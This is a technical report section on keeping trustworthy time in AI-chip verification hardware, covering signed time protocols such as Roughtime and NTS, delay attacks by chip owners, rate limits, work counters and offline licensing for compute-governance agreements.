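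To clear the taint, the program compares its clock with those of its peers. The comparison passes only if each side finds the other's clock consistent and no interruption occurs while the messages are in transit. A program never changes its clock because of a peer.

The scheme tolerates f bad machines out of 2f + 1 because each machine needs f peers to confirm its clock. A bad machine has at most f − 1 bad peers, so at least one confirmation has to come from an honest machine. An honest machine has at least f honest peers, so it can collect enough confirmations even if the bad ones never reply. With three machines, f is 1, and the one bad machine needs an honest one to confirm its clock.

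Without an attack, the clocks on a single server stayed within 50 microseconds of the reference, and those on separate rented machines within about a millisecond. The rented machines did not fully support AEX-Notify, so the team had to imitate part of it. In the attack, they slowed one clock out of three and moved it forward just before each check. Its error stayed within 130 microseconds, while the comparable attack on Triad added 93 milliseconds of error every second. The extra interruptions also reduced the attacked machine's availability to 60%, against 99.98% for the honest ones. A machine with a fast clock failed the checks and became unavailable.

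The team wrote the malicious clock changes into the protected program instead of attacking from outside. This makes the test easier to repeat but leaves out attacks that someone else might devise. For an AI agreement, the more serious limit is the assumption that most machines are honest. A Prover usually runs every machine in its data centre, so all 2f + 1 would be dishonest. The Prover could hold back the authority's replies to all of them, and they would agree on a time in the past. The peer checks would help only if the Verifier or a rival ran more than half of the cluster's machines.

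### Protecting the whole virtual machine

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, and both include a protected time-stamp counter. Under TDX, software inside the virtual machine cannot write to the counter. If the hypervisor shifts the counter while the machine is paused, the processor reports an error when the machine tries to resume. AMD's version, SecureTSC, gives each virtual machine a counter that rises steadily even if the hypervisor or other virtual machines change their own counters.

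Both seem to belong at level T3, since the program reads a local clock and the hypervisor can delay a reading only by pausing the program. Triad and TriHaRd are meant to achieve about the same thing with a cluster. The virtual machine needs no peers, but it still has to get the date from outside.

The drawback is a larger trusted computing base, because the protected area now includes an operating system. Nasrullah and Anwar counted 1,198 vulnerabilities reported in the Linux kernel between 2018 and 2023, 549 of them critical. Researchers also keep finding attacks on TDX and SEV-SNP themselves. Using less code helps but does not guarantee security. ARM's TrustZone, common in phones, gives its protected software its own secure counter and timer, but an attacker who takes over that software also controls its clock. Nasrullah and Anwar's survey lists 50 vulnerabilities in OP-TEE, a widely used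 TrustZone system from Linaro.

### What carries over to a verification module

A module with its own small processor, like the one Petrie and Aarne propose, avoids many of these attacks. The Prover's operating system cannot pause it or add an offset to its counter, so its clock could reach T4 while the power is on. If a designer saves the cost of new hardware by running the checks as a protected program on the Prover's ordinary servers, everything above applies.

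Some of the lessons hold in either case. A power cut affects a module as an interruption affects an SGX program, so the module should treat its time as tainted afterwards until it gets fresh evidence from outside. It should also measure its clock's speed over long periods. Triad's rule of accepting the later time would protect a licence from being extended, but would not protect a waiting period from being cut short.

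The cloud designs all assume an attacker who wants the service to keep running. T3E relies on customers noticing a slowdown, and Triad assumes an attacker will avoid long outages. But a Prover may be happy for its clock to fail, and can blame a fault. Assuming that the Prover wants to keep the clock running is reasonable if the chip refuses to compute whenever its clock is unavailable. A Prover that used the TriHaRd team's attack on such a chip would lose about 40% of its computing time to gain 130 microseconds. If the module only keeps a log, the Prover loses nothing when the clock is unavailable.

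They also assume that the attacker controls the software but doesn't tamper with the hardware. Nasrullah and Anwar describe how an insider could slow a machine's clock by heating its crystal with a laser, which leaves no digital trace. A Prover doesn't need stealth in its own building and can simply replace the crystal. Triad's speed check would probably miss this, because both of its counts normally depend on that crystal. TriHaRd's check against the outside authority could catch it, since a clock running 1% slow exceeds the 960-microsecond tolerance in about a tenth of a second. But the authority's messages reach the machine over the Prover's own cables, where the Prover could delay them.

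## What does a signed time message prove?

Suppose the Verifier runs a time server that the Prover can't tamper with. The server has an accurate clock and a private key, and every verification module holds the matching public key. The Prover, which owns the cables, can copy, delay or drop the server's messages, but it can't forge them.

### Building the protocol

The simplest message is a date with a signature on it. It gives the module only a lower bound on the time, and only if the server never signs a date in advance. The Prover can record the message and replay it once a day for a year.

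A nonce ties the message to one particular request:

1. The module picks a random number, notes the reading of its local clock and sends the number to the server.
2. The server puts the number and the current time, T, into one message and signs it.
3. The module checks the signature, checks that the number is the one it sent, and reads its local clock again.

One signature has to cover both the number and the time. If the server signed them separately, the Prover could pair the signature on a fresh number with the signature on an old time. The number also has to be unpredictable, or the Prover could ask the server in January for a reply to the number that the module will send in June. If the module loses power while it waits for the reply, it should discard the number and start again, because it can no longer measure how long it has waited.

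The module can establish a lower bound on the current time without a clock of its own. The server signed the reply at time T and the module received it afterwards, so the true time on receipt is at least T.

The upper bound depends on how long the round trip took. The server can't have signed the number before the module sent it, so the reply can't be older than the round trip. Let D be the true length of the round trip and R its length according to the local clock. If the clock's rate is within a fraction e of the true rate, then R ≥ (1 − e) × D, so D ≤ R / (1 − e). When the reply arrives, the true time is between T and T + R / (1 − e).

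Only a slow clock can make this bound wrong. A fast clock makes R too long, so the upper bound is later than necessary but still correct. As e approaches 1, meaning the clock may have almost stopped, R / (1 − e) grows without limit. A module with an untrusted clock therefore has no upper bound and can establish only that the time is at least T.

In the following example, T is noon on 1 March and an honest round trip takes two seconds. The module allows for a clock error of 3%, the tolerance listed for OpenTitan's on-chip oscillators.

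| What the Prover does | Round trip by the local clock | What the module concludes | True time on receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the reply promptly | 2 seconds | Between 12:00:00 and 12:00:02.1 on 1 March | 12:00:02 on 1 March |
| Holds the reply for 90 days | 90 days | Between 1 March and early on 2 June | 30 May |
| Holds the reply for 90 days and stops the clock | 2 seconds | Between 12:00:00 and 12:00:02.1 on 1 March (wrong) | 30 May |
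| Holds the reply for 90 days, and the module ignores its clock | Not used | Noon on 1 March or later | 30 May |

The module's clock can be inaccurate because it only has to time the round trip. Suppose the module rejects any reply that takes more than ten seconds by its own count. With a 3% clock error, an accepted reply can be at most 10.3 seconds old. Even if the Prover slowed the clock to a quarter of its proper speed, the reply could be at most 40 seconds old. To pass off a 90-day-old reply as new, the Prover would have to slow the clock by a factor of almost 780,000. Crude frequency detectors would be good enough to guard against this, although they cannot prevent an owner from stretching a 30-day licence. They would not help a protected program that the Prover's operating system can freeze.

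Both bounds apply at the moment of receipt. After that, the module has to count forward by itself, and its uncertainty grows. According to *Roughtime*, the specification of a time protocol (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026), after d seconds the range of possible times has widened on each side by d multiplied by the clock's maximum error per second. A new reply from the server shrinks the range again, if the Prover lets it through.

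### Delay and withholding

A signature prevents the Prover from altering a message sent to its own chip, but not from withholding it (delaying or dropping it). The Prover can decide separately for each message whether to withhold it, and the chip cannot distinguish a withheld message from a broken cable or a server that is down.

Extra cryptography doesn't help detect a delay, because a delayed message is genuine and passes every check that a punctual one would pass. Narula and Humphreys (2017) proved in *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization* that this makes every one-way protocol insecure. In a one-way protocol the time source broadcasts and the receiver only listens, as with satellite navigation. The receiver takes the time in the signal, adds the expected travel time and compares the result with its own clock. If an attacker delays the signal by ten minutes, the receiver sees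 exactly what it would see if its clock were ten minutes fast, so it can't tell the two apart.

Several defences make such an attack harder over the air. A receiver can watch for a sudden rise in signal strength or check the direction the signal comes from, and several receivers can compare their results. Narula and Humphreys explain how a capable attacker gets past each of these defences, for instance by transmitting a second signal that cancels out the real one, or by attacking all the receivers together. A Prover has an easier job than the attacker they had in mind because it owns the building, the antenna and every receiver, so it can unplug the antenna and feed in a recording.

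Detecting delay requires a measurement of the round trip, and so requires messages in both directions. Measuring the round trip is necessary but not sufficient. Narula and Humphreys set three conditions for a two-way protocol, where L is the largest error that the parties will tolerate:

- Both sides must send signals that nobody else can predict.
- No other route may carry a signal faster than the normal one by more than L.
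- The time server must know how long the round trip should take, including the receiver's pause before it answers, and must be able to measure it, in both cases to within L.

They also proved that somewhat stricter versions of these conditions are sufficient. Each condition blocks a particular attack. If the Prover could predict the chip's answers, it could send them to the server at the right moment and deliver the server's message to the chip whenever it liked. If it had a faster route, it could deliver the server's message early and delay the chip's answer by the same amount, so that the round trip looked normal. For example, a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre but 3.3 by radio, so a Prover that used radio instead of fibre could deliver the message 1.7 milliseconds early. That could matter to a location check but not to a licence that lasts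 a month.

In this scheme the server times the round trip with a clock that the Prover can't slow down, so it can detect that a message reached the chip late. But it still has to warn the chip, and the Prover can withhold the warning. It is safer for the chip to treat every new time as provisional until it receives a signed confirmation. Even then, the confirmed time is that of a past moment, and the chip needs its own clock to work out how long ago that was.

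Ordinary time protocols break the third condition because they assume that messages take equally long in both directions. In the Network Time Protocol, a computer notes when it sent its request (T₁) and when it received the reply (T₄), and the server reports when it received the request (T₂) and when it replied (T₃). The computer then estimates how far its clock is behind the server's as (T₂ − T₁ + T₃ − T₄) / 2. If one direction takes longer than the other, the estimate is off by half the difference.

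Suppose each direction takes 20 milliseconds and the Prover adds 960 milliseconds to the reply. The chip measures a round trip of one second and assumes that the reply took half of it, so it sets its clock to the signed time, T, plus 500 milliseconds. The true time is T plus 980 milliseconds, so the clock is 480 milliseconds slow. Delaying the request instead would make the clock fast. The error cannot exceed half the round trip, so a chip that rejects slow replies also limits how far the Prover can push its clock. The Precision Time Protocol, which power grids and other industries use for accuracy better than a millisecond, also assumes that the reply takes half the round trip, and Narula and Humphreys show that this makes it insecure.

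A Prover can also use delay to hide an existing clock error. *TriHaRd* explains that delaying the reply to a slow clock makes its error look smaller. By the formula above, if the chip's clock is an hour behind, holding the reply for two hours brings the calculated error to zero. The only remaining sign is the two-hour round trip, which the chip will miss if it checks only the calculated error.

### When checking the time requires the time

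A module has to verify that the server's public key is genuine. On the web, a certificate shows this, and every certificate has a start date and an expiry date. Obleukhov (2026) points out in *NTS*, an engineer's account of Meta's public time service, that this is circular, because a device must already have the correct time to check those dates.

Obleukhov describes two common ways round the problem and considers both bad. A device can skip the date check until it has set its clock, which leaves it unprotected when it is most exposed. Or the issuer can backdate the certificate's start by a few minutes while devices allow some slack when checking it, with each side guessing how wrong the other's clock may be. The longest permitted life of a new public web certificate is also shrinking. It fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. A module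 that spends a few months in a warehouse could miss several certificates.

Accepting an expired certificate is dangerous if someone has stolen the key that goes with it. A Prover with such a key could pose as the time server to any module that had lost track of the date.

Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, has a similar problem with its authentication service, OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication). Its satellites can't exchange messages with every receiver, and ordinary signatures are long for such a slow channel. Galileo therefore sends a short authentication code with its data and publishes the key to that code about half a minute later. Anyone can produce valid codes once the key is public, so a receiver must be sure that the data arrived before then. To check this, it must already know the time to within about half a minute. A Prover that has set the receiver's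 clock further back than that can wait for the key, forge any data and have the receiver accept it.

OSNMA still gives a receiver with no clock a lower bound on the time. Each key belongs to a particular time, and Galileo does not publish it before then, so a receiver that has the key for noon on 1 March can conclude that it is at least noon on 1 March.

### Network Time Security and Roughtime

The Network Time Protocol dates from 1985. In its basic form, a client sends 48 bytes, receives 48 bytes and accepts the reply without authenticating it. Two newer protocols add authentication, and they suit different uses.

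Network Time Security (NTS) has two phases. In the first, the client opens an encrypted connection like those websites use and checks the server's certificate. Both sides derive a pair of secret keys from the connection, and the server gives the client eight cookies, which are sealed packets that only the server can open. The connection then closes. In the second phase, each request for the time includes a random identifier, one cookie and an authentication code made with the shared keys. The server opens the cookie to recover the keys, then sends back the time with the same identifier, new cookies and its own authentication code. The identifier serves as the nonce, so a replayed reply will not match any open request.

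NTS authenticates replies with keys shared by the client and server instead of signatures, so the client could have written any reply itself. A module can rely on an NTS reply for its own purposes but can't use it to convince a Verifier later. The keys must also stay inside the module. If the Prover's ordinary server opened the connection on the module's behalf, the Prover would have the keys and could forge replies showing any time it chose. A module that opens its own connection needs more code, which adds to the trusted computing base.

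Roughtime uses real signatures and aims for accuracy of seconds, not milliseconds. The client sends a 32-byte nonce, and the reply contains the time and a radius, the server's estimate of its error in seconds. Ladd and Dansarie recommend a radius of at least three seconds for servers that have no information about leap seconds. With a radius r, the bounds derived above become T − r and T + r + R / (1 − e). Signing is slow, so the server hashes a batch of requests into a single value and signs that value together with the time and radius. It then sends each client the few hashes needed to confirm that the client's request is in the batch.

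A client can use Roughtime without knowing the date, because it has no certificate dates to check against its own clock. It holds a list of servers and their long-term public keys, which ideally never change. Each server's long-term key signs a temporary key, along with the earliest and latest times that the temporary key may sign. The only date check the client makes is that the time in the reply falls between them. It can then use that time to check an NTS server's certificate, as Ladd and Dansarie suggest, and get a more accurate time from that server.

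Ladd and Dansarie concede that a stolen temporary key remains a problem even after its last permitted time, because the thief can still sign any time within the permitted range. Suppose the range covers January and the thief uses the key in June. The module may accept a fresh reply dated 15 January, which makes its upper bound wrong by months. Its lower bound is still correct, because the true date is after 15 January. The lower bound would be wrong only if the thief used the key during January to sign a time that had not yet arrived, and that time could be no later than the end of the month.

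Roughtime includes a way to catch a server that signs false times. The client queries at least three servers, run by different parties, one after another. The first request uses a random nonce. Each later nonce is a hash of the previous server's whole reply and a new random number. The second server's signature therefore covers a nonce derived from the first server's reply, which proves that the second server signed after the first.

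Suppose the first server gives 13:00 and the second gives 12:00, each with a radius of three seconds. The second reply came later but gives an earlier time, so at least one of the servers is wrong. In general, the earliest time allowed by one reply must not be later than the latest time allowed by any reply that followed it. The client can publish the replies and its random numbers so that anyone can recompute the hashes and confirm the contradiction.

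A client can miss a slow server if it queries that server first. Replies of 11:00, 12:00 and 12:00 are consistent, because an hour could have passed after the first reply. The client therefore queries the servers again in the same order, and the slow server's second reply of 11:00 contradicts the earlier replies of 12:00. The contradiction alone does not show which server is wrong, though two servers that agree make the third look suspect. Ladd and Dansarie leave open who should judge such reports, and mention an online forum of human observers as a simple option.

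NTS has no comparable check, so its clients must trust the time an authenticated server gives. That would be a serious gap in an agreement between rivals, since each side might suspect the other's server (a later section considers who should sign). But chaining exposes only servers that give false times. If the Prover holds every reply for a week, the times still rise in the right order and pass the test. Roughtime clients also reject replies that take longer than a set maximum, but they measure that delay with their own clocks.

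Roughtime's list of long-term keys is also a weakness for hardware that has to last for years. The protocol currently supports only one signature scheme, Ed25519, which a large quantum computer could break. Ladd and Dansarie expect a later version to replace Ed25519, but a module with these keys fixed in its circuits could not switch to the new scheme.

NTS is more settled than Roughtime. It has been on the Internet's standards track since 2020, as RFC 8915, and Meta opened its public NTS servers to everyone in October 2026. NTS covers only the Network Time Protocol, and its extension to the Precision Time Protocol was still a draft in February 2026, according to *Network Time Protocols (ntp) Internet Drafts*, the responsible working group's list of documents. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves Internet standards, cleared Roughtime for publication in March 2026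 with the status "Experimental", according to the IESG's *Document Action* (2026). The person who forwarded that notice to a mailing list on printing standards remarked that cloud and content-delivery companies already use Roughtime widely.

### A nonce that the software never compared

The protocol works only if the software carries out every check. Project Veraison is an open-source reference implementation of the software that a Verifier would run to judge signed reports from other machines. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found that it left out a check when judging quotes from a TPM. A quote is a signed summary of the software that a machine has loaded, and has a field for the Verifier's nonce.

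Veraison sent a new nonce for each session, and the TPM included it in the quote it signed. Veraison's module for evaluating these quotes checked the signature and compared the software summary with the approved one, but it never checked the nonce, so a quote from an earlier session passed. Veraison also copied the current session's nonce into its signed verdict, which made it look as though the nonce had been checked.

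Sokolov read the code of five such modules. The three for other kinds of hardware compared the nonce, but the two for TPMs did not. Sokolov tested only one of the two TPM modules and used an emulated TPM. A real chip would have made no difference, because the missing check was in the Verifier's software. The fix added one line to extract the nonce from the quote and a short rule to compare it with the session's nonce. With the fix, the same quote passed in its own session and failed when Sokolov replayed it in a new one.

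Veraison writes one copy of the nonce in standard base64, which represents binary data as text, and the other in a variant for web addresses that uses different characters for two of the 64 symbols. Most 32-byte nonces contain at least one of those symbols, so comparing the two texts directly would reject about three in four genuine quotes. An engineer who ran into this might be tempted to switch the check off.

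Sokolov reported the gap on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change that extracts the nonce and tests for replays. A maintainer approved the change, but it leaves out the comparison rule.

In an AI agreement, this bug would have let a Prover present January's report in June. A TPM's signed statements also include its clock reading and reset count, so those would have been out of date too. The Prover could have done this without breaking any cryptography or opening any casing, and the Verifier would still have received a verdict with the right nonce. To guard against this kind of mistake, Roughtime servers should deliberately send a small share of replies with a wrong time and an invalid signature, so that a client that skips the signature check soon runs into errors. A Verifier could similarly test its own software by occasionally feeding it old reports.

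### When a lower bound is enough

Signed time messages give the module a lower bound on the current time. By holding messages back, the Prover can make the module's estimate earlier than the real time, but it can't make the estimate later. Signed time is therefore enough, without a local clock, for any rule where the Prover gains only from a later time.

A module can enforce a waiting period with signed time messages, without using a clock of its own. Suppose it must keep a file locked for at least 90 days after an auditor first sees the file's hash. After the auditor sees the hash, the module sends a nonce and receives a signed time of 1 March, so the auditor saw the hash on or before 1 March. Later the module receives a signed time of 30 May, so it is now 30 May or later and at least 90 days have passed. If the Prover delays the first request, the server signs a later date and the wait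 gets longer. If the Prover holds back the second message, the file stays locked.

Only the first of these messages needs a nonce, because it has to come after the event. Any signed time will do for the second, so the Verifier could publish one signed date a day for all chips to use. If each module stores the latest date it has accepted, replaying an older one has no effect.

Some rules require an upper bound on the current time, which a signed time message cannot prove. For example, a signed time can show that a licence valid until 31 March has lapsed, but not that it is still valid, because the Prover can withhold every message dated after 31 March.

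## Can a chip limit its computing rate without a trusted clock?

A computing rate is an amount of work divided by the time it took, so a chip that enforces a rate limit has to count its operations and measure the time elapsed. If it uses a local clock, the Prover gains by running that clock fast. For example, with a limit of one unit of work an hour, a chip that does 13 units in 10 hours appears to be within the limit if its clock has counted 13 hours. A slow clock tightens the limit and reduces the computing the Prover can do. The Prover therefore gains only if the chip's time is ahead of the true time, which a signed time message can prevent.

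### The token bucket

Network engineers enforce rate limits with a method called the token bucket. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, defines a bucket by its fill rate (r tokens a second) and its capacity. Tokens flow in at the fill rate until the bucket is full. Sending a packet uses up one token, and a packet that arrives when the bucket is empty breaks the limit. In a common variation, each byte uses up a token, so large packets use more tokens than small ones.

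On an AI chip, each operation could use one token. In any period of t seconds, the chip could then do at most as many operations as the bucket holds when full, plus r × t. The fill rate r limits the long-run average, and the bucket's capacity limits the size of a burst. But adding tokens at the right rate requires a clock.

### Credit from signed time

Signed time messages can fill the bucket instead. The module keeps a running total of the chip's operations and lets the chip continue only while

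total work ≤ B + R × (latest signed time − start).

B is a starting allowance of operations, R is the number of operations permitted per second, and "start" is when the counting began. Each message with a later date raises the limit.

A signed time is a lower bound on the true time, so the module never credits more time than has passed. The work therefore never exceeds B plus R times the true elapsed time. If the Prover delays a message, the chip reaches its limit sooner, and if the Prover drops every message, the chip halts once it has used its remaining credit.

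The start date needs more care, because a date that is too early would credit the chip with time before the counting began. An inspector can write the date into the module, or the module can send a nonce when it starts counting and use the time in the signed reply, which cannot be earlier than when it sent the nonce.

Later messages don't need a nonce to enforce the total, just as they don't for a waiting period, so every chip can use the same published messages. An isolated cluster could receive them through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. Petrie and Aarne suggest using diodes to deliver licences, since no data can leak out through them.

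### How bursty the work can be

Suppose an agreement limits a chip to an average of 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the chip can do 10¹⁵, about half the speed that Petrie and Aarne give for NVIDIA's H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. If a signed time arrives every hour, each one adds 3,600 × 10¹⁴ = 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations to the chip's allowance, which the chip can use up in six minutes. It then has to wait 54 minutes, unless it spreads the work out. It can do that with an ordinary local clock, which nobody has to trust because an error in it would not change the allowance.

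A module can also let the chip save unused credit up to a cap. With a day's credit saved, the chip can run at full speed for 2.4 hours, or 2.6 hours if it also uses the credit from the two hourly messages that arrive in the meantime.

| Credit available | Operations | Time to spend it at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 seconds |
| One hour | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 6 minutes |
| One day | 8.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 hours |
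| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 3 days |
| One year | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 36.5 days |

The interval between messages and the cap on saved credit therefore determine how much computing a chip can do in a burst. Without a cap, 100,000 of these chips could sit idle for a year, save credit for more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations and use it all in 36.5 days. A government planning to leave an agreement might do this.

If the cap is so low that a chip can save only an hour's credit, a network failure of little more than an hour stops the chip, even if its owner has kept every rule. For a similar scheme, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, suggests that each authorisation last for days, so that owners have time to repair the connection or carry the messages in on a storage device.

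The cap is also harder to enforce than the average. Suppose the Prover collects a month of published hourly messages, then feeds them to the chip one at a time. Each message adds an hour's credit, which the chip uses before the next message arrives, so the chip's stored credit never reaches the cap. After 720 messages the chip has run at full speed for three days, although the cap should have stopped it after a few hours. Withholding the messages does not raise the average, but it lets the Prover save more credit than the rule permits.

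Nonces largely fix this. The module can accept only replies to its own nonce, and send a new nonce only after it has received the last reply. The Prover can then hold back only one reply. Once it delivers that reply, the next one covers the rest of the month in a single step, and the module cuts the credit for that step to one day. A burst can therefore use roughly three days' credit, made up of one day already saved, one from the old reply and one from the new. The burst would last seven or eight hours at full speed instead of three days. This requires a two-way connection, so a data diode would no longer be enough.

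### Three months between runs

Petrie and Aarne describe a cooling-off rule that halts each job at 10²⁶ operations and delays outside data for three months. This is a very slow rate limit, where B is 10²⁶ operations and R is 10²⁶ operations every three months.

For this to work, the count has to follow the data from chip to chip. In the scheme outlined in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), each result carries a "receipt" for the computing that went into it. Adding up the receipts would count some work twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. The first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the true total is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne therefore have every module keep a separate figure for each chip whose work could have influenced its data. They estimate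 that this list would take up only about 30 megabytes for a million chips.

Data from outside has no such record, so a saved model could pass for fresh training data. Petrie and Aarne would admit outside data if an auditor confirmed that they had inspected it and found that people had produced it. Other outside data would have to wait. Small amounts could enter without inspection or delay, as long as the modules kept a running total.

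The module can time the wait by comparing two signed times, as described earlier, or it can rely on the clock of an auditor, who signs a statement that they saw the data's hash at least three months ago. This statement stays true, so the Prover gains nothing by replaying it, and delaying it only makes the wait longer.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest using a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers extend in blocks. Each block contains a hash of the previous one, which makes it very hard to add an entry to an old block. If the data's hash is in a block from 1 March, the data existed by then, and a signed time of 1 June or later shows that three months have passed. But the module would have to distinguish the public ledger from a private imitation made by the Prover, which takes more code than checking an auditor's signature.

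A job of 10²⁷ operations would involve nine such waits, totalling 27 months. At 10²⁰ operations a second, each of the job's ten runs of 10²⁶ operations takes 11.6 days, so the whole job takes about 31 months. A cluster ten times faster would need just over 27 months.

A Prover could instead run several jobs side by side, each below 10²⁶ operations, and exchange results between them. Petrie and Aarne think delaying the data by a few seconds might be enough to slow this down, since chips that train a model together exchange data constantly. The module could impose this delay by holding incoming data in a buffer, but three seconds of traffic from an 800-gigabit-per-second network card would fill 300 gigabytes. Modules could measure such a delay if each requested a signed time every second, but they could not measure a much shorter one.

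### Limits on network bandwidth

Some proposals limit how quickly chips exchange data. This can hinder large training runs, and it doesn't require access to the code or the model. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of 128 chips. Data would move quickly within a pod but at about 1 megabit a second between pods, compared with a normal 400 gigabits.

They base the figure on Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When several pods train such a model together, each has to send and receive about 810 gigabytes of corrections every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A pod that only answers users' questions needs about 85 kilobytes a second, because text is compact. Scher and Thiergart assume that training methods for slow connections could send 100 times less data, 100 times less often, which leaves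 13.1 megabytes a second, still about 100 times their cap. At that cap, loading the model into a pod would take 75 days, so they would allow a fast connection occasionally, for example once every 48 hours.

Signed time can enforce this cap over hours or days if the module counts bytes instead of operations. Each hourly message would add 450 megabytes of credit. Even with the slow-connection methods, one exchange of corrections takes 8.1 gigabytes, which uses 18 hours of credit regardless of connection speed. Ending the occasional fast connection also needs no clock if the rule limits its volume instead of its duration. An hour at 400 gigabits a second would let through 180 terabytes, so a limit of one terabyte would be much safer.

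Signed time puts effectively no cap on the rate over milliseconds, because at 400 gigabits a second an hour's saved credit crosses the wire in 9 milliseconds. This matters if the aim is also to stop pods from jointly running a model too large for one of them, which Scher and Thiergart consider as another use of bandwidth limits. Two pods sharing a model like Llama would have to pass about 33 kilobytes between them for each token (a word or piece of a word). A strict cap would hold them to about four tokens a second, but with an hour's saved credit they could exchange the data for 13,700 tokens almost at once.

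Outside messages come too slowly to prevent this. A round trip to a server 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds over optical fibre, and the module must also check a signature each time. Even ordinary software with a local clock has trouble at this scale. According to Arch Linux's *TC(8)* manual page, Linux's token-bucket filter can send data at exactly the set rate up to 1 megabit a second. At much higher rates, it keeps to the set rate on average but may send far faster for milliseconds at a time.

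The module could trust a local oscillator for short intervals. The cap would then rise in proportion to the clock's speed, so a clock running 3% fast would allow 1.03 megabits a second instead of 1. A large error is tolerable because the proposed cap is about 100 times below what training needs. The crude frequency detector described earlier would let the clock run at up to four times its proper speed, which would still leave the cap about 25 times below that need. The module can also combine the local clock, which would space out the data, with signed time, which would limit the hourly total. A fast clock would then let the Prover bunch its traffic but not send more per hour.

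The other option is a device from the Verifier on the cable between pods, which releases data on a fixed schedule. The gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* does something similar at the edge of a data centre. It intercepts each packet and sends it on with new timing, so nobody can hide a message in the gaps between packets. A cap between pods would need nearly 800 such devices for 100,000 chips. They would have their own oscillators and would still be in the Prover's building. However, the Verifier could design and inspect them without access to the AI chips. Both proposals depend on physical monitoring, because a hidden link would bypass the device. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

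### Counting the work

Signed time replaces the clock, but a rate limit also needs a work counter that the Prover cannot reset or bypass, and the counter is harder to build.

The count must survive a power cut. Saving it at every step would be too slow, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving it about once an hour and adding a capacitor with enough charge for one last save when the power fails. Without a capacitor, the module could round the count up each time it starts. This is always safe for the Verifier, because it only uses up credit, but it could waste much of an honest owner's allowance. Meta's training run for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, according to Petrie and Aarne. If each interruption had cut the power to every chip and used up an hour's credit, Meta would have lost more than a third of its allowance.

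Clock cycles are the simplest thing to count. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) uses them in a licensing scheme because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip is in use. A chip probably also has several clocks that it could compare to detect tampering. To limit operations, the module could assume that the chip does the maximum possible number of operations in every cycle. Slowing the clock would not help the Prover if the arithmetic ran on the same clock, because the work would slow down too. The drawback is that a chip waiting for data would use up its allowance as fast as one working at full capacity.

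Counting the operations themselves would be fairer. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and network traffic, according to Ansari. But they are meant for debugging, and users can reset them. O'Gara and colleagues therefore call for secure meters, which would measure the same things but reset only when the rules allow it.

A Prover might still tamper with the wires that feed a meter. Petrie proposes firmware that compares several meters and cancels the chip's remaining allowance if they disagree. The chip must also check its count against the limit often, so Petrie suggests tying this check to operations the chip has to perform frequently.

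A separate guarantee processor could keep the count instead. It could read the chip's counters, scan the programs sent to the chip or estimate the work from its power use. Ansari notes that one processor is easier to enclose than meters throughout the chip, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip.

Petrie's off-switch design takes the opposite approach and spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add about 0.5% to an H100. Every block controls a small but essential part of the chip, such as a switch that routes data, and has its own usage allowance. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip. To use the chip without permission, a Prover would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging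 the circuits beside them, or find a way to compute using only parts that no block controls. To prevent the latter, Petrie proposes auditing the layout to make sure that every path runs through several blocks.

These blocks could not use the signed-time formula directly. Their allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on, and in the main design they keep no record of earlier messages, so a Prover could refill the allowance with the same signed time after every restart. Each block therefore sends a fresh nonce with its request. The Verifier's server could do the calculation itself and grant only as much work as the elapsed time permits, so the chip would not need to handle dates.

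Baker and colleagues point out that a Verifier can work out how many operations chips did by measuring their power draw from outside, given only their energy efficiency. A few standard meters may be enough for a whole data centre, but measuring each chip precisely could mean fitting thousands of devices between chips and their power supplies. A digital energy meter also contains a clock, because it adds up power over time. If that clock runs slow, the meter records too little energy, which benefits the Prover, so a lower bound on the time doesn't help. The Verifier would have to protect the meter's clock or check its speed.

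None of these counters is ready for use in a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

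## Can a licence expire without a trusted clock?

Under offline licensing, an AI chip computes only while it holds a valid signed licence. The chip checks the signature itself and needs no network connection, so the owner of an isolated cluster can bring in licences on a storage device. O'Gara and colleagues think governments may choose offline licensing if the risks of AI development come to warrant it, or for less trusted actors.

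The authority stops the chips by no longer signing licences. Petrie prefers this to a remote "off" signal because nobody can reliably send a signal to a chip if its location is unknown and its owner has shielded it and taken it offline. A Prover that blocks messages to a chip also blocks its licences, so the chip eventually stops.

Intel sells Xeon server processors with features that it can activate remotely after the sale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a precedent. AI chips do not yet have licensing mechanisms (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026).

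A chip need not stop completely when its licence lapses. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that a full shutdown is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same system. A gentler scheme, which Ansari attributes to a RAND report, cuts chips to 1% of their normal performance. But a cluster that normally does 10²⁰ operations a second would still do 10¹⁸, and reach 10²⁵ operations in 116 days. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ as a possible initial ceiling for a training run, so such a fallback would delay a forbidden run without preventing it.

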